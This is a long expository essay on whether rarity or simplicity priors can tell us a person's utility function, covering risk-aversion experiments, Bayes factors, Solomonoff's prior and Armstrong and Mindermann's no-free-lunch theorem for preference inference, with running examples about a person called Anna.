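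For the same reason, the prior makes identical predictions when all the payoffs are twenty times as large. In the experiment, the average number of safe choices rose to 6.0 at those payoffs, and to 7.2 among 18 people who faced payoffs ninety times the original. Harrison et al. (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, suggest that the order of the tasks may have affected these results, since everyone had already made the low-stakes choices. This could explain part of the increase, but it would not make the prior's predictions for the original payoffs more accurate.

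Considering only four sums of money might seem artificial. An observer could instead divide the range from 10 cents to $3.85 into one-cent steps and spread probability evenly over all the ways of dividing the total utility among those steps. This prior implies that almost everyone's utility is close to linear and that about 93% of people should make exactly four safe choices, but only 26% did. It therefore predicts too little variety, whereas the prior over four sums predicts too much.

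Steps of about 25 cents would give roughly the right amount of variety, although the average would be about four safe choices instead of five. But we know to choose 25 cents only because we have seen the results. An observer who sets up the prior this way is using information about people, which a counting prior was supposed to do without.

### The reversal test

There are better arguments from rarity, and the best known is probably Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. They discuss people who think a safe method of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. If asked whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead, most of these people would say no. That answer commits them to the view that the current level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.

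Bostrom and Ord argue that it would be a surprising coincidence if the current level of intelligence were a local optimum. Intelligence could have had a wide range of values, and only a few of them are likely to be local optima. So someone who opposes both raising and lowering it should explain why the current value is one of the few. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

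They consider four kinds of answer:

- Evolution may have found the best value. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to optimal, because natural selection would have removed much worse ratios.
- Change may be too expensive. The metric system may be better than the American one, but switching could cost more than it is worth.
- Change may be too risky, if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains.
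- We may have no duty to create better-off people. On a "person-affecting" view of ethics, only benefits to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, count.

Bostrom and Ord accept that such answers sometimes succeed. For instance, making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and require changes to clothes, buildings and vehicles. But they do not think any of the answers justifies opposing higher intelligence. They think the evolutionary answer fails because modern life makes different demands from life in the Pleistocene and because evolution selects for reproduction rather than well-being.

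They also say that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. They add that the status quo is sometimes a local optimum for an obvious reason. For example, if we care about equality, we have a reason not to make a person of average welfare either better or worse off, because both changes increase inequality.

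To deal with transition costs and some of the other answers, Bostrom and Ord add a "double reversal test". Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless someone intervenes. If we think we shouldn't add more poison to prevent this, we seem to accept that higher intelligence would be good even after considering the costs and risks of the transition.

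This kind of reasoning is more convincing than the argument about Anna, for two reasons. One is that it does not rely on counting all possible functions. If we gave each level of intelligence an independent random value, a given level would have a 1/3 chance of being better than both its neighbours, so local optima would be common. They are rare only if the value of the consequences changes fairly smoothly with intelligence, which is a plausible assumption about the world, but a counting prior would not give us that assumption.

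The other reason is that the process that determined our present intelligence did not select for the best consequences, so we have little reason to expect the current value to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord agree that the argument from rarity loses its force when we do have such a reason, as with the size of the heart. This is premise 2 again, but for intelligence it may be roughly true.

Anna's preferences are different, because they can develop around the status quo. Suppose she wants neither more cafés on her street nor fewer. This need not be a coincidence, even though many other numbers of cafés are possible. She grew up on the street and became fond of it as it was. She may also have stayed because she liked it, while people who wanted more cafés moved away.

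Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to check whether a judgment is justified. They are mainly concerned with ethical judgments, and they do not count the judge's own fondness for the status quo as a defence. They add that the test also applies to prudential decisions, which concern what is good for the person deciding. The test does not show how likely a person is to have made either kind of judgment. Indeed, they proposed it because they believe unjustified preferences for the status quo are common.

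The test may still tell us something about what Anna would want on reflection. If she opposes new cafés because she thinks they would be bad for the neighbourhood, and thinks losing one would be bad too, she might change her mind if she can't find a reason why the current number is best. If she simply likes the street as it is, the test gives her no reason to stop liking it.

### An observer who knows nothing

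A defender of the counting prior might say that all these objections use information the prior is not meant to include. On this view, an observer who knows nothing should spread probability evenly, and can revise it as he learns more.

Even if that is true, nobody judging a human being is in this position. We may know nothing about Anna in particular, but we know she is human, and we can infer a great deal from that. A doctor who has never met a patient still expects the patient's body temperature to be near 37 degrees Celsius, because she knows about other patients. She does not treat every temperature between 0 and 100 degrees as equally likely.

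An even spread of probability is reasonable for some questions about people. If all we know is that Anna has two nieces and a favourite among them, we can give each niece a probability of one half, because we have the same information about both. But we have more evidence about whether Anna is averse to risk. We know that people have often been short of money, that the first few dollars tend to meet more urgent needs than later ones, and that most of Holt and Laury's participants were averse to risk. An observer of an artificial agent with an unfamiliar design might have much less evidence.

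The defender could accept this and use the even spread only as a starting point. But then the observer has to update on everything he knows about human beings before he draws a conclusion about Anna. He can't infer from the rarity of concave functions alone that her utility is probably not concave.

Some even spreads also make this kind of updating impossible. Suppose the observer treats each person's utility function as an independent random draw, so that one person's choices are no evidence about another's. He could watch a million people make Holt and Laury's ten choices, see three quarters of them make between four and six safe choices, and still give the next person only a 30% probability of doing the same.

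If an observer's prior treats the utilities of different outcomes as independent, learning that Anna would hate to break her left arm tells him nothing about how she would feel about breaking her right. To generalize from what he sees, he needs a prior that treats similar outcomes as likely to have similar utilities, and different people as likely to have similar preferences.

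## Can rarity make evidence count for more?

We can learn little from the share of possible functions that have a certain shape about whether Anna's function has it. The same kind of counting is more useful when we apply it to evidence. If very few patterns of choice would pass a test, passing it is a good sign that something other than chance produced the pattern.

For example, in Holt and Laury's ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery, the risky lottery becomes steadily more attractive, so someone who likes money and maximises expected utility never goes back to the safe lottery after leaving it. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit this pattern. A person who tossed a coin for every choice would produce one of the 11 about 1% of the time, but 184 of the 212 participants did so in the first round. The pattern is about 93 times as likely for a consistent chooser as for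 a coin-tosser.

This argument avoids the main objection to counting because it doesn't assume that anyone's utility function was drawn at random. Random choice is one hypothesis about how a participant answered, and it is realistic because some people answer carelessly. But the result is evidence only against that hypothesis. Someone who follows a rule of thumb, such as taking the risky lottery whenever its better prize is more likely than not, will also never go back.

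### Tests that random choices fail

Economists use similar reasoning when they test whether a shopper's purchases fit any utility function that favours having more. If Anna buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, and later buys B when she could have bought A with money to spare, no such function fits both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that involve longer chains of purchases.

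A shopper can also pass because the test was easy. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, therefore measured how well such a test detects random choice:

power = share of randomly generated sets of purchases that fail the test

Suppose Anna spends 12 dollars a week on fruit. Apples cost 1 dollar and pears 2 dollars in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. Her purchases contradict each other only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper fruit in both weeks. If she divided her money at random each week, with every division equally likely, this would happen with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The power is therefore 11%, and a consistent shopper is only 9/8 times as likely to pass as a random one.

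More observations make passing much stronger evidence of consistency. If Anna shops for ten weeks at each set of prices, a random shopper would pass only about 3% of the time, so passing favours consistency by a factor of about 29. In more complicated cases, simulation gives the test's power, and *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) provides algebraic formulas for its minimum value.

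Even after a person passes a powerful test, many explanations of their choices remain possible. If Anna always spends half her money on each fruit out of habit, she passes, because someone with a certain utility function would buy exactly the same things.

### Hit rate minus area

Power describes a test, but we may also want to compare theories that allow different amounts of behaviour. Selten's *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991) analyses a simple score for this purpose:

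m = r − a

Here r is the hit rate, the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that allows every outcome has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores zero.

We can apply the formula to the number of safe choices that Holt and Laury's participants made at the original payoffs. If we treat the numbers from 0 to 9 as equal parts of the space, the scores are:

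| Predicted number of safe choices | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 (linear utility) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 or more (aversion to risk) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Any number | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Risk aversion predicts correctly much more often than linear utility, but it allows five times as many outcomes, so the two get the same score. The range from 4 to 6 scores best, but this is not very impressive because the range was based on the data.

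The tie depends on how we divide up the space. If we count all 1,024 patterns of answers instead, every prediction in the table except the last allows at most a handful of patterns, so its area is close to zero. The score then almost equals the hit rate, and risk aversion easily beats linear utility.

This happens in many experiments on risk. In *An Application of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success*, Hey (1998) ranked theories using one experiment with 15 pairwise choices and another in which people ranked 11 risky options. There are 32,768 ways to make 15 choices between two options and almost 40 million ways to rank 11 options, so a theory can allow thousands of rankings and still have a tiny area. The experimenters in a later study, *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success*, picked questions on which the theories differed sharply.

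Area is even less helpful for a theory that consists of a formula with a few adjustable numbers. As Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, the predictions of such a theory have an area of exactly zero, however flexible the theory is. The measure-zero argument about linear utility has the same problem, and the solution is similar. We can ask whether a theory comes close instead of whether it fits exactly.

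### Restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure closeness directly. They generate random patterns of behaviour, find the version of a theory that fits each pattern best, and record the remaining error. They then divide the average error by that of a simple baseline:

restrictiveness = average error of the theory on random patterns / average error of the baseline on the same patterns

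A restrictiveness of 0 means that the theory can fit anything, and a restrictiveness of 1 means that it does no better than the baseline. The researchers illustrate the difference from Selten's area with two theories about a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second number to be larger than the first. The other allows only pairs that fall on the black squares of a fine chessboard. Both have an area of one half, but the first has a restrictiveness of about 0.30 and the second only 0.02, because every pair is on or near a black square.

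Their main example is cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities as well as to have curved utility for money. For a lottery that pays a high prize H with probability p and a low prize L otherwise, the predicted certainty equivalent c satisfies

c^α = w(p) × H^α + (1 − w(p)) × L^α, where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

α controls the curvature of utility, while γ and δ control how the person weights probabilities. If all three equal 1, the formula gives the lottery's average payoff, the baseline. An alternative model, disappointment aversion, keeps α but uses a different weighting function with a single adjustable number, which measures how much the person dislikes results worse than the certainty equivalent.

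Fudenberg and colleagues tested both theories on the average certainty equivalents that 179 people gave for 25 lotteries. They also report each theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that it achieves on the real data.

| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

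The 95% is weaker support for prospect theory than it looks, because a restrictiveness of 0.28 means the theory would also have removed 72% of the baseline's error on random patterns that favoured larger prizes and better chances. Disappointment aversion removes 53% of the error on random patterns but only 27% on real ones, so it rules out more behaviour, including much of what people actually do.

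Prospect theory's restrictiveness also depends on the choice of lotteries. It is 0.57 on a set of lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 on a set with six. If we want a good fit to be informative, we should ask people about more complicated lotteries.

### A Bayes factor for a shape

These measures do not give a probability that Anna's utility function has a certain shape. A Bayes factor comes closer to doing so. On the grid of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 dollars, the unrestricted model is the even spread over all increasing functions. The concave model uses the same spread but leaves out every function that isn't concave.

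Now suppose Anna answers some questions about gambles on these sums. Within the unrestricted model, Bayes' rule gives

posterior share of concave functions = prior share × P(answers | concave) / P(answers | unrestricted).

The concave model gives Anna's answers the probability P(answers | concave), because it contains exactly the concave functions, in their original proportions. Dividing both sides by the prior share therefore gives the Bayes factor for the concave model against the unrestricted one:

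Bayes factor = posterior share / prior share

With four exchangeable increments, concave functions have a prior probability of 1/24. If their probability is 80% after Anna's answers, the Bayes factor is 0.8 / (1/24) = 19.2.

In this sense, rarity can make evidence count for more. The posterior share can't exceed 1, so evidence can multiply a prior share of 1/24 by up to 24, but a prior share of 1/2 by at most 2. Rarity only sets a higher limit, though. Anna's answers still have to raise the share from 4% to 80%, and a rarer shape would need stronger evidence to reach 80%.

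To get the odds that the concave model is right, we have to multiply the 19.2 by the prior odds. An observer who started with even odds between the two models ends at 19.2 to 1, while one who started at 1 to 100 ends at about 1 to 5. The count doesn't determine these prior odds, only how probability is spread within each model.

To judge whether Anna's utility is concave, it is clearer to compare concave functions with non-concave ones than with the unrestricted model, which contains both. The odds of concavity were 1 to 23 before her answers and 4 to 1 after them, so her answers multiplied the odds by 92. An observer who relies on a base rate of two thirds starts at 2 to 1 and ends at 184 to 1. One who starts at 1 to 1,000 ends at 92 to 1,000, or a probability of about 8%. One who takes his prior odds from the count starts at 1 to 23 and ends at 4 to 1, which is the same 80% as before.

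The factor also depends on the spread. For the sums 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, about 74% of functions are concave under an even spread over the ways of dividing the total utility, so answers about those sums could favour the concave model over the unrestricted one by a factor of at most about 1.4.

### Lindley's paradox

The choice of spread matters most when one hypothesis specifies an exact value. Suppose we ask Anna many times for her certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars. Her answers average 48 dollars, with a standard error of 1 dollar, which is the typical size of a chance error in the average. Exactly linear utility implies a certainty equivalent of 50 dollars, and her average is two standard errors below that. A conventional significance test would reject linearity at the 5% level.

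To calculate a Bayes factor, we need to say what we expect if her utility isn't linear. A single value has a prior share of zero, so we compare probabilities per dollar instead of shares. If her true certainty equivalent is 50, an average of 48 has a probability of about 0.054 per dollar, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The alternative could be either of these:

- Her true certainty equivalent is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 dollars. An average of 48 then has a probability of about 0.10 per dollar, and the Bayes factor for linearity is 0.54, which is nearly 2 to 1 against it.
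- It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. An average of 48 then has a probability of 0.01 per dollar, and the Bayes factor is 5.4 in favour of linearity.

Widening the range tenfold has made the support for exactly linear utility ten times as strong, although Anna's answers are the same. Statisticians call the conflict with the significance test Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily resolve it. If the standard error fell to 10 cents and the average were 49.80 dollars, the significance test would give the same result as before, but with the wider range the Bayes factor for linearity would be 54.

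The arithmetic is correct in every case. The wide alternative puts most of its probability on values such as 10 or 90 dollars, which Anna's answers rule out, so it should lose support. Einsiedler notes that statisticians call this penalty the Occam factor and often regard it as an advantage, because it counts against theories that are too flexible. But the penalty is useful only if somebody has reason to take the alternative seriously. Nobody who knows much about people would think a certainty equivalent of 90 dollars is as likely as one of 45.

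Anna's answers can't count against linear utility by more than a factor of 7.4, whichever alternative we choose and whatever its spread. The alternative that does best predicts exactly 48, and it beats linearity by that factor.

### Choosing the spread

People who use these methods know that the results depend on the spread. In an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) compare choosing the spread to choosing the alternatives in a power calculation, which researchers do using intuition and prior knowledge. They prefer a uniform spread partly because it leaves less room to choose a spread that gives a convenient answer. Even so, researchers must first decide which patterns are possible, and the lottery example excludes patterns in which people prefer worse prizes.

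Researchers commonly try several spreads as a precaution. When Fudenberg and colleagues replaced the uniform spread with 100 others, the restrictiveness of prospect theory stayed between 0.27 and 0.32. It was 0.29 when they allowed patterns in which people sometimes prefer a worse lottery. These results are reassuring, but the alternative spreads were all close to the original.

In a follow-up, *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) made a larger change. They drew their random patterns from a Gaussian process, which favours smooth ones, and let the prizes and probabilities vary continuously. The restrictiveness of prospect theory fell to about 0.12. We can't attribute the whole fall to the new distribution of patterns, because the set of lotteries changed too. But in both papers, the two numbers that control probability weighting add more flexibility than the one that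 controls the curvature of utility. Comparisons between theories may therefore be more reliable than the restrictiveness figures.

Einsiedler instead takes a distribution for α, γ and δ from a meta-analysis of earlier measurements of people, because researchers who use prospect theory don't regard every combination as equally plausible. They expect utility to be close to linear and γ to be well below 1. She then tests how well the theory predicts new data without being fitted to them. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it has after fitting, expected utility keeps 85%, and disappointment aversion keeps 3%. She also finds that the formulas alone exclude little behaviour, and that the distributions from earlier research exclude most of what the formulas allow.

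We could do the same for Anna. Suppose surveys found certainty equivalents for her gamble spread fairly evenly between 30 and 55 dollars. Her average of 48 would then have a probability of 0.04 per dollar if her utility were not linear, and the Bayes factor for linearity would be about 1.35, which is hardly any evidence. This figure is easier to defend than 0.54 or 5.4, because the alternative describes real people. But it relies on the kind of knowledge that goes into a psychological prior, and we would still need prior odds.

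## Do simpler utility functions deserve more belief?

An observer who distrusts counting might still get prior odds from a simplicity prior, because he can measure the length of a function's description without studying Anna or anyone else.

### The universal prior

The best-known simplicity prior is the universal prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964 on predicting sequences of observations. To apply it to preferences, we choose a programming language and write each utility function as a program that takes an outcome and returns a number. If the shortest program for a function is n bits long, the function gets a weight of 2^(−n). A function that needs 20 bits then has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30.

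This avoids having to spread probability evenly over infinitely many functions. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so we can list them all, and their weights add up to a finite total as long as no program is the beginning of another. Every function a computer can calculate gets some probability. Exactly linear utility has a short program, so its probability is no longer zero. Bounded and unbounded functions both get some probability, whereas the measures built from random increments gave boundedness a probability of either 0 or 1.

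However, the weights depend on the language. In one language, linear utility might take 10 bits and logarithmic utility 16, which makes linear utility 64 times as probable. Another language might have a short command for logarithms but need a long one to return a number unchanged, which would reverse the two lengths. The odds in the two languages would then differ by a factor of 4,096. Offsetting that difference would take eight independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other.

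Defenders of the prior reply that any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through a translator. Description lengths in two languages therefore differ by at most the length of the translator, a result called the invariance theorem. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any particular sequence of observations, we can make the difference as large as we like by choosing the languages. Even a 1,000-bit translator allows two observers' prior probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10^301.

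The universal prior comes with a guarantee. Suppose an observer loses one bit whenever he gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits if he gave it 1/4, and so on. If he combines many hypotheses, and one of them has a weight of 2^(−n), he will never lose more than n bits beyond what that hypothesis would have lost, whatever Anna does. But an observer who gives each of two options a probability of 1/2 loses only one bit per choice. If the right hypothesis about Anna takes 1,000 bits to describe, the guarantee is no better than assigning equal probabilities until she has made more than 1,000 choices.

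The guarantee also requires only that every hypothesis has some weight, not that shorter hypotheses have more. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, explains why the method predicts well. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), some arguments for simplicity in artificial intelligence were really about how much computation is needed, and the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true has no serious foundation.

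### Do people act on simple functions?

A more specific argument for using the universal prior on people is that they usually act for purposes others can understand, so a fairly short utility function should explain most of what they do. A utility function that awards a point for each thing Anna happens to do would take a list as long as her life to write out. If that list were the shortest description of her behaviour, her behaviour would look random. The universal prior gives the short function far more weight than the list.

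This is a good reason to prefer some short function to a list of acts, but it doesn't help us choose among short functions. Linear utility, logarithmic utility and loss aversion all have short descriptions. Linear utility would have the shortest description in most languages, yet only about a quarter of Holt and Laury's participants chose as it implies. An observer who gave linear utility odds of 64 to 1 because of its brevity would have been badly wrong about them.

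The argument also assumes that a function that rewards Anna for whatever she does must be a list. The function could instead refer to a program that produces her behaviour, and then it might be hardly longer than that program.

### The utility function of a physical object

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses the universal prior to define preferences for any physical system. His example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Nothing in the grid comes labelled as an agent, so he asks how probable each utility function u is, given that a structure s exists at a certain time. Bayes' rule gives

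P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is the prior, and Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to put s there.

Suppose a million structures could occupy the same space, and only ten of them serve u very well. An agent maximising u would choose each of the ten with a probability of about 1 in 10. If another function rises with disorder, half a million structures might serve it equally well, and an agent maximising it would choose each with a probability of about 1 in 500,000. Finding one of the ten is therefore much stronger evidence for u than finding one of the half million is for the disorder function. Rarity matters here, as it does in powerful tests of consistency, because it affects the likelihood.

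Oesterheld acknowledges that the prior over utility functions is ultimately subjective and that nobody can compute the result, even in theory. He also says that fully defining P(s | u) seems to require settling the dispute over what rational choice is. For Anna, the main difficulty is the phrase "approximately rational". If the likelihood doesn't account for loss aversion, we will treat her loss aversion as evidence about what she wants.

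### Anna's policy has many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether simplicity could identify a person's irrationality as well as her goals. They describe her behaviour by a policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. In a single choice like Anna's, it does the work of a utility function. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so

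p(R) = π.

The observer knows π completely and has to find p and R. Watching Anna longer can't help him, because he can already predict everything she will do.

According to their no-free-lunch theorem, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π. In Bayes' rule, the probability of Anna's policy given R is an average over possible planners, weighted by how probable each planner is. Without a prior over planners, this likelihood is undefined, and so is the Bayes factor.

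This can lead anyone who acts on Anna's behalf to serve her badly. Suppose the best available result for her is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a helper's plan achieves v. The plan falls short of the best by 1 − v, or by v if Anna wants exactly the opposite. One of these numbers is at least 1/2, so a helper who can't rule out either reward function risks at least half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

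Suppose that Anna really values every dollar equally and that her planner counts losses double. The bet to lose 100 dollars or win 110 then looks to her like an average loss of 45 dollars, so she refuses it. The table gives this explanation and five others. If we extend all six to everything else she does, they predict exactly the same behaviour.

| What Anna wants | How she chooses | Refusing the bet was |
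|---|---|---|
| More money, with every dollar equal | Counts losses double | A mistake |
| More money, with losses mattering twice as much as gains | Picks the best option | Right |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks the best option | Right |
| Nothing | Behaves as she does whatever she wants | Neither |
| To avoid doing whatever she in fact does | Picks the worst option | A mistake |
| Less money, with every dollar equal | Reverses her goal, then counts losses double | Right |

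Armstrong and Mindermann call splits like those in the third, fourth and fifth rows degenerate. The last row is the true split with both the goal and the planner reversed. Under that split, Anna wants less money, so she does the opposite of what she wants each time she collects her pay. Refusing this bet happens to suit her, because the bet would have gained her 5 dollars on average.

### Why the strange explanations are short

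A simplicity prior usually overcomes no-free-lunch theorems, because it favours some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Here it may not, because anyone who has a program for Anna's policy can build the degenerate splits with a few extra instructions:

- If she wants nothing, the reward function returns 0 every time. The planner ignores it and runs the program for π.
- If she wants to do whatever she does, the reward function runs the program for π and returns 1 for the action it produces and 0 for any other. The planner is "greedy", meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which takes a short loop.
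- If she wants to avoid whatever she does, the reward function returns −1 where the greedy version returned 1, and the planner picks the lowest number.

The true split can't be much shorter than these, because we can turn it into a program for π by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for Anna's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these conversions adds at most 50. The true split must then take at least 999,950 bits, and each degenerate split takes at most 1,000,050. The reversed split adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner, so it is about as long as the true split.

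The example leaves open whether the universal prior favours the true split or the degenerate ones. If the true split took 999,950 bits, it could be up to 100 bits shorter than a degenerate one, and the prior would favour it by a factor of up to 2^100. If it took 1,000,200 bits, the prior would favour each degenerate split by a factor of at least 2^150. Anna's behaviour can't change these odds, since all the explanations predict it equally well.

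### What the results assume

The paper makes three claims, and the support for them differs:

- Behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward function. The proof needs only the assumption that any rule for turning reward functions into policies could be someone's planner.
- The degenerate splits are among the shortest that fit, and reversing a split barely changes its length. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions above take few instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the true split could be a single symbol and its rivals extremely long.
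- Any split that people would find reasonable is well above the minimum length. This is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The conclusion that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate split depends on it.

One of their arguments for the conjecture is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A reasonable split has to specify how large such a bias is in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that a reasonable split contains choices that Anna's policy does not determine. For example, people disagree about whether the common answers to Allais's problem are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, despite a long search, nobody has found a simple method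 for inferring goals and biases from behaviour.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. A reasonable split may be very complicated, but the behaviour it has to produce is complicated too, and the question is whether anything shorter could produce it. A description that contains more information need not be longer. For example, a chess program might search for checkmate. A table of its moves in every position would not include a goal, but the shortest way to generate the table might be to write "search for checkmate" and let the program run. The split into a goal and a search would then also be the simplest explanation.

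A similar construction works in physics. We can replace any set of laws and initial conditions with a single law stating that exactly the observed events happen, and that law is hardly longer than the shortest program that produces the events. Few physicists would conclude that simplicity doesn't help us find the laws of nature. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture may still be right about people, but only if human behaviour, unlike the chess program's, has a shorter explanation than a division into sensible goals and imperfect planning.

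The reversed split is harder to dismiss, because it differs from the original by only a few symbols. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language designed for minimising costs, the shortest description of an ordinary shopper might assign each option the amount she would spend and then pick the lowest. If we read those numbers as rewards, the same program describes someone who wants to spend as much as possible but always picks the option she likes least. The program is the same length on both readings, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

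Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the difficulty. A planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner would normally run the policy once for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid this if allowed to read the reward function's code. Limiting the length of the planner or the reward function separately doesn't help either, because each degenerate split already has one very short part.

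### Assuming that Anna is roughly rational

We could take it as known that Anna is roughly rational and use simplicity only to find her goals. This rules out explanations in which she wants nothing or always picks the worst option, but not the one in which she wants to do whatever she does, since that makes her perfectly rational.

We can exclude that explanation too by requiring her utility to depend on outcomes, such as sums of money, and not on the acts themselves. This is reasonable for most bets, but it is an assumption about what matters to her. If we also assume that she makes no mistakes and that only her final wealth matters, her refusal has to come from sharply concave utility, which has the absurd consequences that Rabin described. We therefore have to allow for mistakes, and our conclusion depends on which ones we allow.

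Recent work shows how much conclusions about a person's preferences depend on the assumptions behind them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what to do. Suppose an observer assumes that the learner has "no regret", meaning roughly that her average loss from not knowing the best course of action shrinks towards zero. In general, he can then infer only which action she prefers in each situation, not how she compares the others. If he instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which costlier mistakes are rarer, he can bound the error in his estimate of her reward function, with the bound depending on how often she encounters each situation. But according to the paper, this model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

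Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a person evaluates four stories for children. The observer knows that exactly four features of a story matter and how strongly the person believes each feature to be present in each story. Her four evaluations give him four equations with four unknowns, which he can solve to work out how she would value any other story. He doesn't need a simplicity prior because he already knows so much about what she values and believes.

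Simplicity can still help us choose among realistic planners once psychology has given us a short list of them. If experiments show that people commonly count losses double, then linear utility with loss aversion explains Anna's refusal of a small bet more simply than a utility function that bends sharply at her current wealth and has to bend again whenever her wealth changes.

### Looking inside the brain

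The theorems concern behaviour, so facts about the brain might separate explanations that behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls.

Alice might call because she wants to win money and believes, from the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she might call because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes, from his manner, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart if we could see how she decided. If she estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called because they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted to win. If she estimated them from Bob's behaviour and called because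 they were below one half, we would conclude that she wanted to lose.

If Alice is human, watching her play other games would usually be enough, although we would be relying on assumptions about how people think. Looking inside her head also requires assumptions, because we have to know that the quantity we have found is her estimate of her chance of winning. In a comment on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Steven Byrnes asks whether even a perfect model of a brain would be enough without some rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

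Facts about the brain could still tell us a lot about Anna. Suppose her brain correctly calculates a bet's average payoff, and a separate fear response then makes her refuse. That would be good evidence against the explanation that she wants nothing. But it would not settle whether her fear is part of what she wants or an obstacle to getting it, which is how the first two rows of the table differ. Armstrong argues that such cases may be common because the brain often reuses parts for different purposes. For example, moral judgments about purity draw partly on disgust.

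### Do the strange explanations matter in practice?

If every explanation predicts the same behaviour, we can ignore the differences when predicting what Anna will do. They matter when someone has to choose for her or decide whether a choice was good for her. An adviser who thinks she values every dollar equally but is too afraid of losses would accept the bet for her. One who thinks losses really matter twice as much to her would refuse it, and one who thinks she wants less money would give her savings away.

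Nobody takes the last adviser seriously, of course. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often reach the same conclusions. They infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour as well as which goals are likely. (Where such assumptions should come from is a separate philosophical question.)

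Armstrong explains why more data about behaviour would not replace assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. Suppose Anna says, "I wish I weren't so afraid of losing money." This may mean that her fear is a bias. But speaking is also behaviour, so if we assume that she wants to do whatever she does, she said it because she wanted to. Her words help us only if we assume that they often describe her preferences.

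We might not need many such assumptions. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough to make sense of psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. If Anna refuses single bets but approves of a policy of accepting them, her approval is some evidence that her refusals are mistakes, provided it is less biased than her actions.

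We can therefore reasonably ignore the strangest explanations in practice, but simplicity doesn't justify ignoring them. The realistic dispute is whether Anna's loss aversion is a mistake or a preference, and both explanations are short.

### Are human values too complex for simple theories?

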